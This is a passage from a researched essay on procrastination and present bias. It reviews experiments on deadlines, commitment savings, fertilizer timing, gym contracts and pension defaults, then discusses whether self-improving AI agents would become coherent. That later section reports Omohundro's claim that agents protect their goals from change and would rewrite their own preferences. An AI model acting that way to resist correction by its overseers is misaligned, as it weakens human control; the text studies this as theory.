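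The researchers therefore looked for mistakes in other ways. They asked another 645 people how sure they were of their valuations, and repeated some of the questions. Discount rates fell with delay only a tenth as much among answers that people were sure of and gave consistently as among the rest. The link between doubt and hyperbolic choices also appeared among 500 people choosing between food-delivery vouchers, some of which they actually received. Choices became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebra problems and set a 25-second limit.

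These results also fit poorly with Sozou's explanation, because Enke and colleagues told people in the hypothetical problems to assume that the later payment was certain. They fit even less well with the principle that choices reveal wants, because people who undervalue a mirror lose money and get nothing in return, so their choices reveal no preference. The results fit Socrates' view rather well, since the error is one of measurement and people who were confident of their measurements discounted nearly exponentially.

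Some present bias remained, though. In a front-end-delay design, people choose between money now and in six months, and between money in six months and in twelve. The gap is the same, so difficulty judging its length can't make the answers differ. People were still more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, by 3 to 4 percentage points a year, and those who doubted their answers showed this no more than others. In the mirrors, the difference was reversed. These designs therefore avoid the problem, and they indicate a much smaller present bias than the shape of the curve suggests.

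The Berkeley experiment also kept the gap fixed, at one week, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to its finding about effort. The Paris study of administrative forms estimated discount rates from choices with different delays, so its rates may partly measure how well people handle such questions. That wouldn't by itself explain why the effort rate predicted late forms and the reward rate didn't.

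Ruth could well save the wrong amount, because it is hard to work out what a contribution today will be worth in thirty years. But she has already decided that the form is worth filling in, and the calculation is no harder in December than it was in January.

### A habit nobody taught

Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, offered a different diagnosis in a 2010 LessWrong essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic*. She was responding to a post about people who neglect very productive opportunities. The post's half-serious example was a man who wants above all to become a great comedian and prepares by watching old episodes of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*.

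Salamon compares him to an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. We don't suppose that the child is afraid of success. Most possible answers are wrong, and nothing has guided him to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are likewise ineffective, and in her view neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly enough toward the few that work. People do have goals in a limited sense. They tell stories about them, look for activities that suit the part, and feel pleased or disappointed by the results. But there is much that they don't do automatically:

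- ask what they are trying to achieve
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and how to track their progress
- become really curious about anything that would help
- gather that information, for instance by finding out how other people reached similar goals
- test many methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track of which work
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best
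- make sure that the goal is really theirs, and settle doubts about it in advance so that the doubts don't keep draining their energy
- use their surroundings and the people around them to stay motivated through frustration and temptation

Salamon writes that "we mostly just do things", in a passage that the LessWrong user chrislakin quotes in a follow-up. People act from habit or convenience, or they remember the goal and pick something that feels connected with it.

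This account fits the comedian well, and also the unhappy employee who never works out what would improve matters. Neither neglects a means they endorse, though both may endorse looking for one. Someone in the middle of a long project might readily agree that she should spend an hour finding out how it is going, but never do so because nothing in her routine prompts her to.

chrislakin suspects that many such people are pursuing something else. Someone who says she wants to get fit but chooses only exercise that is fun and sociable may mainly want fun and company. This is the revealed-preference reply again, and here it would be fairly easy to test. If people lack a habit, then asking them regularly what they are trying to achieve, and what would get them there, should change what they do. If they want something else, they should answer the questions and carry on as before.

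Ruth wouldn't gain much from the questions, since she knows her goal and has the form that would advance it. Nor would someone who can explain on Monday exactly how she will talk herself out of it on Saturday. Only the last item on Salamon's list, about staying motivated, might help them, and it assumes there is a temptation to overcome.

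## What deadlines, commitments and defaults reveal

The rival explanations of Ruth's delay recommend different kinds of help, so experiments that change people's circumstances can test them. They predict roughly the following:

- If Ruth is present-biased and knows it, she should want a commitment device. If she is naive, she won't see the need for one, and she should be wrong about what she will do.
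- If she avoids bad feelings, it should help most to make the task less unpleasant, or to let it happen without her having to think about it.
- If her mind is divided, her far-sighted part should want to bind the rest of her, so she too should want commitment.
- If the decision is too difficult for her, simplifying it should help.
- If she has a settled preference for leaving the form alone, she should feel no regret and have no wish to be bound. She should also undo anything that others arrange for her, as long as undoing it is easy.

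Demand for commitment looks like the most decisive of these tests, because someone with settled preferences gains nothing by restricting herself.

### Deadlines people set for themselves

For more than twenty years, the standard evidence came from *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In its main experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents, each containing 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day a document was late. One group had weekly deadlines, students in another chose their own, and a third group had only the final deadline. According to the paper, many students chose to bind themselves with earlier deadlines, which helped somewhat, but the weekly deadlines helped most. Present bias with partial foresight would explain all three results.

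The journal retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had examined the data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* and concluded that someone had tampered with them or made them up. Students with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, and those with a single deadline made 71. That gap of 2.5 standard deviations is larger than the height difference between men and women. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 students had exactly the same number of corrections as another student on each of the three documents.

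In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), the same researchers concluded that someone had also altered the final grades of 13 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines in a classroom study from the paper. Twelve of the changes favoured the paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

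Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, and the deadlines they chose were on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the last possible date. But the deadlines made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Even in the group with weekly deadlines, people handed in only 52 percent of the documents. A nearly identical experiment a year earlier, with 120 people, gave the same result. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but an effect as large as the original one would have been obvious.

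Two older experiments had already suggested that deadlines can do harm. For *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) paid people 95 dollars if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 percent of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40 percent of those who also had weekly targets. *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that deadlines did not help them complete more tasks. The students tended to wait until a deadline was close and then run out of time, because they had misjudged how hard the task was.

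These results don't fit well with Kleinberg and Oren's model, in which an early deadline can get a student to finish her course. A deadline also takes away the chance to work on a better day, and in practice this loss can outweigh the benefit. Yet a deadline did get more new staff to join one employer's pension plan. The size of the task may explain the difference, since Ruth can fill in a form on the last evening but nobody can fit 12 hours of studying into it.

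### Savings accounts with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new kind of account. Each client chose a target date or amount and couldn't withdraw anything until she reached it, except in an emergency. A client who trusted herself to leave her savings alone had no reason to want this, since an ordinary account paid the same 4 percent interest. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28 percent) accepted the offer.

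After a year, clients chosen for the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos more than the control group, which was about 8 dollars, or roughly 80 percent of their starting savings. The estimate is imprecise. The bank had also visited another group at home to encourage saving, without offering the new account, and the difference in average savings between that group and those offered the account could be chance. However, clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings at all.

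The survey had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Women who were more impatient in the first choice than in the second were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Present bias with foresight predicts this, though the result is only marginally significant, and the difference among men could be due to chance. Women might also have wanted to keep money away from their husbands. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, but single women in the Philippines often live with relatives who may ask for money too.

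After a year, half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The lock kept clients from spending their savings, but they still had to bring money to the bank, the step most like filling in Ruth's form. The bank offered to move money into the account automatically, but only two of the 202 clients agreed. Many said they didn't use their other account regularly enough for this to be useful.

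*When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine account that required regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for missing them. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted. Those clients apparently saw that they needed a commitment but misjudged how strong it had to be. O'Donoghue and Rabin's partly naive people make the same kind of mistake.

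### Accepting a commitment by mistake

So far we have assumed that people who accept a commitment want to be bound. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), an experiment with 1,248 people at a gym. They offered people a choice between a sum of money outright and the same sum only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times. Someone who trusts herself to go should take the money outright, since she can go anyway. Many people chose the conditional payment, and the contracts led those who accepted them to exercise more.

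But the researchers also offered contracts that paid people only if they went *fewer* than a certain number of times. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

Few people can need protection from both too little exercise and too much. Many who accepted both kinds of offer had probably misunderstood them or not thought hard about them. These mistakes don't cancel out when researchers count how many people accept. Suppose a commitment is worth minus 2 dollars to everyone, and each person misjudges its value by 5 dollars, half of them upward and half downward. Half will think it is worth 3 dollars and accept it. An economist counting acceptances would conclude that half the population had a self-control problem and knew it, although nobody did.

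Carrera and colleagues also found that people who accepted commitments were hardly more time-inconsistent by other measures than people who refused. When the researchers made some people more aware of their time inconsistency, their demand for commitment fell. This suggests some people accept a commitment because they are too confident of meeting its terms.

This criticism weakens some experiments more than others. The proofreaders saw a screen that invited them to set deadlines, and they may have entered some dates because it seemed the natural thing to do. The Philippine clients heard about the account from a marketer who came to their home or business, and some of those who never made a second deposit may have opened the account to be polite. The Berkeley experiment holds up better because the students who accepted its commitment had earlier cut their same-day work by more than those who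 declined, and people choosing at random would not show that pattern.

In his response to the retraction, Wertenbroch regards it as fairly well established that people want commitments, but he thinks his own paper did not prove that commitments help them. The gym experiment suggests nearly the opposite, since the contracts made people exercise more, but accepting one was poor evidence of a self-control problem.

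### An offer just after harvest

Researchers can avoid having to interpret people's requests by varying the timing of an offer themselves. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011) did this with maize farmers in western Kenya in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*. In earlier trials on local farms, half a teaspoon of fertilizer per plant had earned a return of 52 to 85 percent a year after labour costs.

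Most farmers seemed to agree that fertilizer was worthwhile. Of those in a demonstration programme, 97.7 percent said they planned to use it the next season, but only 36.4 percent did. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In interviews before the earlier trials, fewer than 2 percent of farmers said fertilizer was unprofitable, while 79 percent said they didn't have enough money. But farmers do have money just after the harvest, and hardly any buy fertilizer then.

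Duflo and colleagues explain this with a present bias that comes and goes. A farmer who feels patient at harvest time plans to use fertilizer, but sees no reason to walk half an hour to town for it now when he could go in two months. He overestimates the chance that he will still feel patient then. If he doesn't, he spends the money on something else, so he uses fertilizer only if he is patient both times. The researchers estimate a 38 percent chance that he is patient each time, so he uses fertilizer in about 14 percent of seasons. If an offer at harvest gets him to buy whenever he is patient then, he uses it in 38 percent.

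To test the idea, they assigned farmers at random to receive different offers:

| Offer | Farmers | Used fertilizer that season |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 28% |
| Free delivery, offered just after harvest | 179 | 38% |
| Free delivery, offered at a time the farmer chose before harvest | 208 | 47% |
| Free delivery, offered when the crop needed fertilizer | 135 | 33% |
| Free delivery at half price, offered when the crop needed fertilizer | 133 | 41% |

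The farmers who got no offer had used more fertilizer in the past, so these figures probably understate the effects. In the main analysis, which adjusts for this, free delivery just after harvest raised use by about 17 percentage points, and a half-price offer made later raised it by 14. Free delivery saved most farmers only a short walk, worth much less than half the price of the fertilizer. Offering free delivery late raised use by about 10 points, which could be chance. The difference between the early and late offers is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.08).

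If farmers failed to buy fertilizer only because choosing and buying it was difficult, the late visit should have helped about as much as the early one, because it made the process just as simple. A farmer with a settled view that fertilizer isn't worth its price should have turned it down at harvest too. The early offer didn't seem to work by teaching farmers anything, since their fertilizer use returned to its usual level the next season.

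It is harder to rule out that farmers wanted to protect their money from other demands. A patient farmer whose relatives often ask for cash might also benefit from buying early. To test this explanation, the researchers bought maize from some farmers at a good price just before making the offer. These farmers had more cash to protect, but they were not significantly more likely to buy fertilizer.

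Duflo and colleagues also see evidence of foresight in the times that farmers chose. Before the harvest, 44 percent asked for a visit right after it, and 52 percent asked for a later one. A farmer who trusted himself would have chosen the later visit and had the use of his money in the meantime. But the split is close to what coin tosses would produce. The model also predicts that farmers who choose their own time will use less fertilizer than those who all get the early offer, but they used slightly more. The random variation in timing is better evidence of present bias because it doesn't depend on farmers' reasons for choosing a time.

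### Members who stay away

The Kenyan farmers in this model are too optimistic about themselves, and gym records provide more direct evidence of such optimism. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than 70 dollars went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over 17 dollars a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them 10 dollars a visit. Eighty percent of monthly members would have paid less for the same visits without a contract, and the average loss over a membership was about 600 dollars.

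A present-biased member with foresight might choose the contract on purpose, because each visit is free once she has paid for the month, which gives her one less reason to stay at home. But she would have a realistic idea of how often she would go, whereas members expected to go 9.5 times a month and went 4.2 times.

Monthly members were also slow to cancel. They could do it in person or by sending a note, but on average 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership. At 70 dollars a month, a member would pay over 160 dollars for that delay. Monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, though they paid extra for the right to leave at any time.

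DellaVigna and Malmendier consider several explanations for these findings. Forgetfulness would explain late cancellation, and pressure from sales staff would explain most of the findings, but neither would explain the mistaken forecasts. All the findings are consistent with members being naive about their present bias, or with members overestimating how efficient they will be in future, for example by imagining that next month will be less busy. Members who paid the most per visit also tended to take the longest to cancel, as one would expect if a single kind of overconfidence caused both.

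The second explanation is close to the idea that people put off exercise because they expect to feel more like it tomorrow, and it doesn't require present bias. Avoidance could also delay cancellation, since a member who cancels has to admit that she has stopped going. Settled preferences are much harder to square with the records, because even a member who wanted to go only four times a month could have paid less to do so.

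### When doing nothing is enough

If Ruth's employer had enrolled her automatically, she would have been saving all year without filling in a form. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that introduced automatic enrolment in 1998. Of the employees hired under the new rule, who were in the plan unless they opted out, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Many of the new participants also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked for them, though few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

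People with a firm preference against saving would have opted out, so most of the extra participants had no such preference. But the result hardly distinguishes between the other explanations. Present-biased employees put off opting out just as they would have put off signing up. Those who dread thinking about old age avoid both decisions, and those who find the choice difficult may take the company's choice as advice.

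Simplifying the decision also helps, but again the reason is ambiguous. In *Simplification and Saving* (2013), Beshears and colleagues studied employees who could join a savings plan by accepting a preset contribution rate and mix of investments instead of working out their own. Enrolment rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. This could be because people found the full decision too difficult, or because they were present-biased and the simpler form took less effort that day.

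Automatic enrolment raises savings much less in the long run. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), analysed nine US retirement plans and estimated that it raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Employees often change jobs, sometimes before they can keep all of their employer's contributions, and they withdraw much of the money when they leave. Some plans also raise each person's contribution rate automatically over time, but this added only another 0.3 percent of income. On the first scheduled date, 40 percent of employees with this default had their rate increased, and more opted out later.

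Inertia can't explain why people opt out or withdraw their savings, because both require them to act. Some presumably never wanted to save more, as the revealed-preference view would suggest. Others may have wanted to save until leaving a job gave them access to the cash. In an earlier scheme called Save More Tomorrow, people agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions, and could leave at any time. Ashraf and colleagues report that these people's saving rose from 3.5 percent of their income to 13.6 percent over 40 months. They had volunteered, so they were probably keener to save than the average employee. But the contrast with those who opted out or withdrew their savings suggests that defaults last longer when people endorse them.

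### Comparing the explanations

| Result | Favours | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders set deadlines but did no better | Present bias with partial foresight | Careless choices |
| Philippine clients locked up their savings | Present bias with foresight, or a divided mind | Politeness, or pressure from relatives |
| People accepted contracts to exercise both more and less | Confusion about the offers | Misplaced confidence, for some |
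| Free delivery worked better just after harvest | Present bias with too little foresight | A need to protect cash |
| Gym members overestimated their visits and cancelled late | Naivety about present bias | Mistaken forecasts about time or mood |
| Automatic enrolment raised participation | No single explanation | Present bias, avoidance or difficulty |
| Employees opted out of increases and withdrew savings | Settled preference | Present bias |

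Naivety about present bias has the best support here, because the strongest evidence comes from the timing of the fertilizer offers and from the gym members' forecasts, and neither depends on people asking for commitments. The evidence for foresight is weaker because much of it consists of people accepting commitments. People might also want commitments because of either present bias or a divided mind, as Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge, and they treat their result as support for either theory.

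Settled preferences probably explain why some people opt out, but not why gym members would pay extra for the same visits. Researchers have hardly tested avoidance as an explanation. To do so, they would have to make a task less unpleasant without also making it shorter or changing when it is due. Automatic enrolment spares Ruth both the hour of work and the dread, so we can't tell from its success which had been stopping her.

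## The case that pressure toward coherence would remove these failings

The people in these experiments used deadlines, locked accounts and defaults to work around their failings. An artificial agent might remove its failings instead. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would turn their goals into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. He argued that they would then come to act roughly like the rational agents of economics.

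Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that an agent that finds a better algorithm does better from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to look for one. It also has a reason to look for faults that make it waste things it values. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards.

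The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument. In his version, set out in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent has circular preferences among three cities in California and pays 50 dollars for each taxi ride to a city it prefers. After three rides it is back where it started, 150 dollars poorer, and perhaps willing to go round again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Yudkowsky thinks a large family of theorems supports the general point, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies in *There are no coherence theorems* that any theorem shows this.

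Competitors have an incentive to find such faults, so Omohundro thinks that both markets and evolution push agents toward rationality. But markets and evolution only penalise faults that somebody is exploiting now. A self-improving agent could search its own design for every fault, including those nobody has found, and would want to remove them "if it is not too expensive".

In Yudkowsky's version, the agent can correct itself without knowing any theory of rationality, as long as it notices that it has spent 150 dollars and gained nothing. Its programmers might notice first, and training that rewards good results would tend to remove the habit even if nobody noticed.

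### Selling the same swap twice

A trader can also profit from preferences that change with time, as Ruth's do, even though hers don't go in a circle on any one evening. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent with the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + t), with *t* in days. The agent can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
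|---|---|---|
| Value on Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Value on Tuesday | 16 | 30/2 = 15 |

Suppose the agent begins with a claim to the 16. On Monday, a trader offers to swap it for the 30 for a fee of 1. The agent accepts, because 10 − 1 is more than 8. On Tuesday, the trader offers to swap back for a fee of 0.5, and the agent accepts again, because 16 − 0.5 is more than 15. It now has the 16 it started with and has paid 1.5. If the trader does this every week, the agent loses 78 a year.

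Miller and Yampolskiy point out that such an agent can still be rational as economists define the word. On each day it has consistent preferences and acts on them, and the agent on Monday disagrees with the agent on Tuesday as two people might. That is a fair defence of the agent's taste for early rewards, but not of the two trades, which leave it worse off by both days' standards. By Monday's weights the agent ends up with 8 − 1 − 0.25 = 6.75, when it could have had 8 by refusing to trade. On Tuesday it has the 16 it prefers, but less money than if it had made neither trade.

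*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a similar example about risk. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90 percent chance of five million, but most also prefer a 45 percent chance of five million to a 50 percent chance of one million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone gets nothing or gets to play for a prize, and a switch sets the prize to either the certain million or the 90 percent chance of five million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch from the certain million to the gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back, because she is now choosing between a certainty and a risk.

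An obvious reply to these examples is that the trader makes money only from naive agents. An agent with any foresight would refuse the first trade, because on Monday it can predict that it will swap back on Tuesday and never receive the 30 it paid for.

But the sophisticated agent loses value too. On Monday it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, yet it settles for the 16 because it can't trust itself to wait, and so loses 2 units by Monday's weights. A week earlier, the 30 is worth 3 and the 16 about 1.8, so by those weights the agent gives up 40 percent of the value it could have had. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that some outcomes are out of reach for such an agent only because its future self would disobey. On Monday it would therefore give as much as 2 units for anything that guaranteed the 30. A commitment device could guarantee it for this one choice, while a change to the agent's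 discounting could settle all its later choices too.

### Fixing the date

The change that Miller and Yampolskiy describe is small. The agent replaces its discount function 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where *m* is the number of days since it made the change. Suppose it does this on Monday. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/(1 + 0 + 1) = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/(1 + 1 + 1) = 10. These are the same values as on Monday, so the agent turns down the trader's second offer and waits for its 30.

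This works because *t* + *m* is always the number of days between the repair and the payment. Wednesday is two days after the repair whether the agent is choosing on Monday or on Tuesday, so its weight never changes. The repaired agent is still impatient at first. If it were offered a choice between 16 on the day of the repair and 30 the next day, it would take the 16. A year later it would wait for the 30, because the two days would then have weights of 1/366 and 1/367.

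A similar repair would get Ruth to fill in her form. With a β of 0.75, the naive Ruth put it off every day. Suppose that in January she could permanently fix her weights, so that the first day counts in full and every later day counts three-quarters. She would still put the form off on the first day, for the same reason as before. But on the second day she would fill it in, because the second and third days would have equal weight, and waiting again would save no effort and lose another day's benefit.

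Omohundro expects agents to protect their utility functions from change, since a future self with different goals would work toward different things, but he allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might make itself value retaliation, even when retaliating would hurt it, to deter others from harming it. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this idea to time-inconsistent agents, whose future selves are in a sense other agents. Such an agent can improve its future selves' behaviour by changing what they want.

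They also argue that the agent can't be content for its future self to use different weights, because if it were, those would already be its weights. Someone who waits until tomorrow to decide what to eat is not a counterexample, because she already wants to eat whatever she will feel like eating then.

The outcome depends, however, on when the agent fixes its weights. If it waits until Tuesday, *m* is 0 on Tuesday and it takes the 16. The trader can't exploit it after that either. Yudkowsky makes the same point about someone with circular tastes in pizza toppings. There are six ways to rank three toppings, and any of them would stop her paying for trades that bring her back to the topping she started with. So coherence pressure would close the gap between what an agent judges best and what it does, but it could do so by changing either one. Ruth could become coherent by deciding that she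 never cared much about the pension.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an agent might not repair itself at all, and Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it may have reason to fear what it would become.

### Three routes to coherence

An argument about money pumps doesn't change anyone by itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways in which the incentives behind it could make agents more coherent:

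1. The agent has a reason to reform its own preferences.
2. Whatever produces the agent, such as a designer or a selection process, has a reason to make it more coherent.
3. Coherent agents have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

The repair of the discount function illustrates the first route. To illustrate the second, Grace imagines a program called Assistant-Bot that shops for its user. It buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one that includes morning classes for 7 dollars, then accepts a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership that includes morning classes the user can't attend. Even if Assistant-Bot never notices, its user and its makers have a reason to fix the program.

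Makers may also remove quirks that aren't incoherent. Grace imagines an AI that buys a red ball for 15 dollars because it is Tuesday, after its owner has refused to pay 13. The AI's preferences might be consistent, with red balls worth more on Tuesdays, but the AI and its owner together could have done better.

The third route, competition, makes a population more coherent only if those who lose either learn from it or disappear. People who overpay for a gym do neither, or do so slowly. The gym records show that health clubs made money for years from members who overestimated how often they would go and kept paying. A trading program that keeps losing money, however, is much more likely to be switched off.

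The three routes would also act on agents with conflicting parts. Omohundro notes that when a whole system behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each rational. Grace compares such an agent to two people who take turns driving the same car toward different towns. They cover less distance in either direction than one of them could alone. If either the planner or the doer in Ruth's head won every evening, she would at least stop spending effort on the struggle.

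It is less clear that pressure toward coherence would remove avoidance. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is a high count, it can raise the number without playing, but if its goal is to win games, changing the number achieves nothing. Similarly, an agent that wants a good pension has no reason to leave a pension statement unopened, but one that wants pleasant thoughts about its pension may have a good reason to. Yudkowsky grants that people might simply value some feelings, such as the comfort of certainty, but warns that they may be giving up a great deal for a minute of that comfort. An agent that weighed this and still preferred comfort would not be making a mistake that pressure toward coherence could correct. Most designers, though, would have little reason to build an agent that dreads bad news.

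### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has objected that coherence rules out less than it seems to. As Grace presents it, the objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The agent that met the trader might likewise have wanted to swap on Monday and swap back on Tuesday, just as people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home without anyone thinking the airline has tricked them.

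If so, we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it will be coherent, including whether it will pursue its goals effectively.

Grace has two replies. The first is that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Agents are more likely to start with muddled preferences about ordinary things, such as money or clicks, than with a desire for an exact sequence of twitches. An AI that starts this way will probably end up with less muddled preferences about the same things. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve rather than start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin.

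The second reply is that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants, even if an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look coherent. Grace gives the example of two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

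Shah's objection resembles the economists' view that Ruth's choices reveal what she wants, and Grace's reply helps against both. A woman who doesn't care about her pension and a woman who keeps meaning to sign up may both leave the form in the drawer for a year, but only the second would welcome a way to change. The reply works only if there is something inside the agent to conflict, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what, besides behaviour, counts as a preference in a machine. In a later summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), she restricts the claim to entities that have preferences their choices could thwart. Shah's objection still applies to systems that want nothing, but those systems also can't neglect means they endorse.

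### Why people have stayed inconsistent

If these pressures are general, they should have made humans coherent too. Grace concedes that they evidently haven't been strong enough to do so in hundreds of thousands of years. People still make the inconsistent choices about gambles that Yudkowsky described, for example. Grace also suggests that other pressures may have pushed the opposite way, since a social animal can gain from hypocrisy. Praising thrift while spending freely could be one case.

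AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent must meet before the prospect of loss will change it:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third is less trivial than it looks, because an agent that has paid to trade its way back to what it started with might reason that since each trade was an improvement, the whole series was too.

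Ruth meets some of these conditions. She may not see the pattern while she is in it, but by December she could hardly miss it or think the loss too small to matter. She fails the fourth condition, because she can't set her β to 1. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that economists have never modelled agents who repair their own time inconsistency because people can seldom change their preferences much. To show how natural the urge to improve oneself is, Omohundro cited a human self-improvement industry worth 8 billion dollars. The industry's size is also some evidence that self-improvement is hard, since people who could fix themselves once would not need to keep buying self-help books.

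Software may differ from brains mainly in this fourth respect. The procrastinators who improved after brain stimulation needed seven sessions, and the researchers could not choose exactly what to change. A programmer can copy a program, alter the copy, run both versions on the same decisions and keep the one that does better. She can undo a change that fails or install a successful one in every other copy, whereas each human being has to overcome procrastination separately. A program with access to its own code could do all this without her. Grace makes the general point that the strength of the pressure depends on how difficult reform is, which depends on the tools available for it.

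The advantage is smaller when nobody knows where the preferences are. Adding *m* to a discount function is easy if the function is a line of code, but Omohundro recognised that a system's first goals may be buried in a complicated algorithm. A neural network learns its behaviour by adjusting a huge number of internal weights, and there may be no single number that sets how it treats delay. Its makers would have to train it to behave differently and check what else had changed, though that is still far easier than retraining a person.

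Yudkowsky doesn't expect any real agent to be perfectly coherent, because checking every belief and preference against every other would take too much computing. He claims that people won't be able to predict a large, specific inconsistency in a sufficiently advanced agent, since the agent could easily find any inconsistency that we could easily find, and fixing it would be worthwhile. He allows for exceptions, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and whose makers prevent it from modifying itself. Leaving a form for a year when filling it in would be worth seventy times the effort is the kind of failing that outsiders can predict, so if Yudkowsky is right, it should be among the first to disappear. A fault could remain indefinitely if it lost the agent less than the computing needed to find it.

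## How time inconsistency could persist in an artificial agent

Some agents would never need the repair, because their preferences don't change as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which agents these are. Let d_s(t) be the weight that an agent deciding at step *s* gives to a reward at step *t*. They prove that the agent's plans stay fixed in every possible environment if and only if, for each *s*, there is a number α_s such that

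d_s(t) = α_s × d_1(t), for every *t* from *s* onward.

An agent's preferences are sure to stay consistent over time only if its later weights are a rescaling of its first ones. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles the value of every plan and leaves their order unchanged. Any other change can reverse the agent's preference between two plans. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 on day 31. At the start she gives day 30 about 1.03 times the weight of day 31, but on day 30 she gives it 1.2 times the weight. She will change her mind about any two sums whose ratio lies between 1.03 and 1.2. Here the ratio is 1.1, so she prefers the 110 dollars at the start and the 100 dollars on day 30.

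Suppose the weights depend only on delay, so that a reward *n* steps away always has weight D(n). A reward at step *t* is t − 1 steps away at step 1, and t − 2 steps away at step 2. The theorem then requires D(t − 2) = α_2 × D(t − 1) for every *t*. Each further step of delay must therefore shrink the weight by the same factor, which is exponential discounting.

Agents whose weights depend on the date can be consistent with a wider range of weightings. For example, an agent is consistent if it gives full weight to everything up to step 1,000 and none to anything later. The agent that Miller and Yampolskiy repaired is also consistent.

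### An agent that always waits

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an inconsistent agent can do. An agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits: 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. One agent counts rewards at the current and next steps in full and ignores later ones. Another discounts exponentially, with δ = 0.9.

| Step | Reward now | Reward next step | Two-step agent | Exponential agent |
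|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | waits | waits (0.50 against 0.60) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | waits | waits (0.667 against 0.675) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | waits | collects (0.75 against 0.72) |
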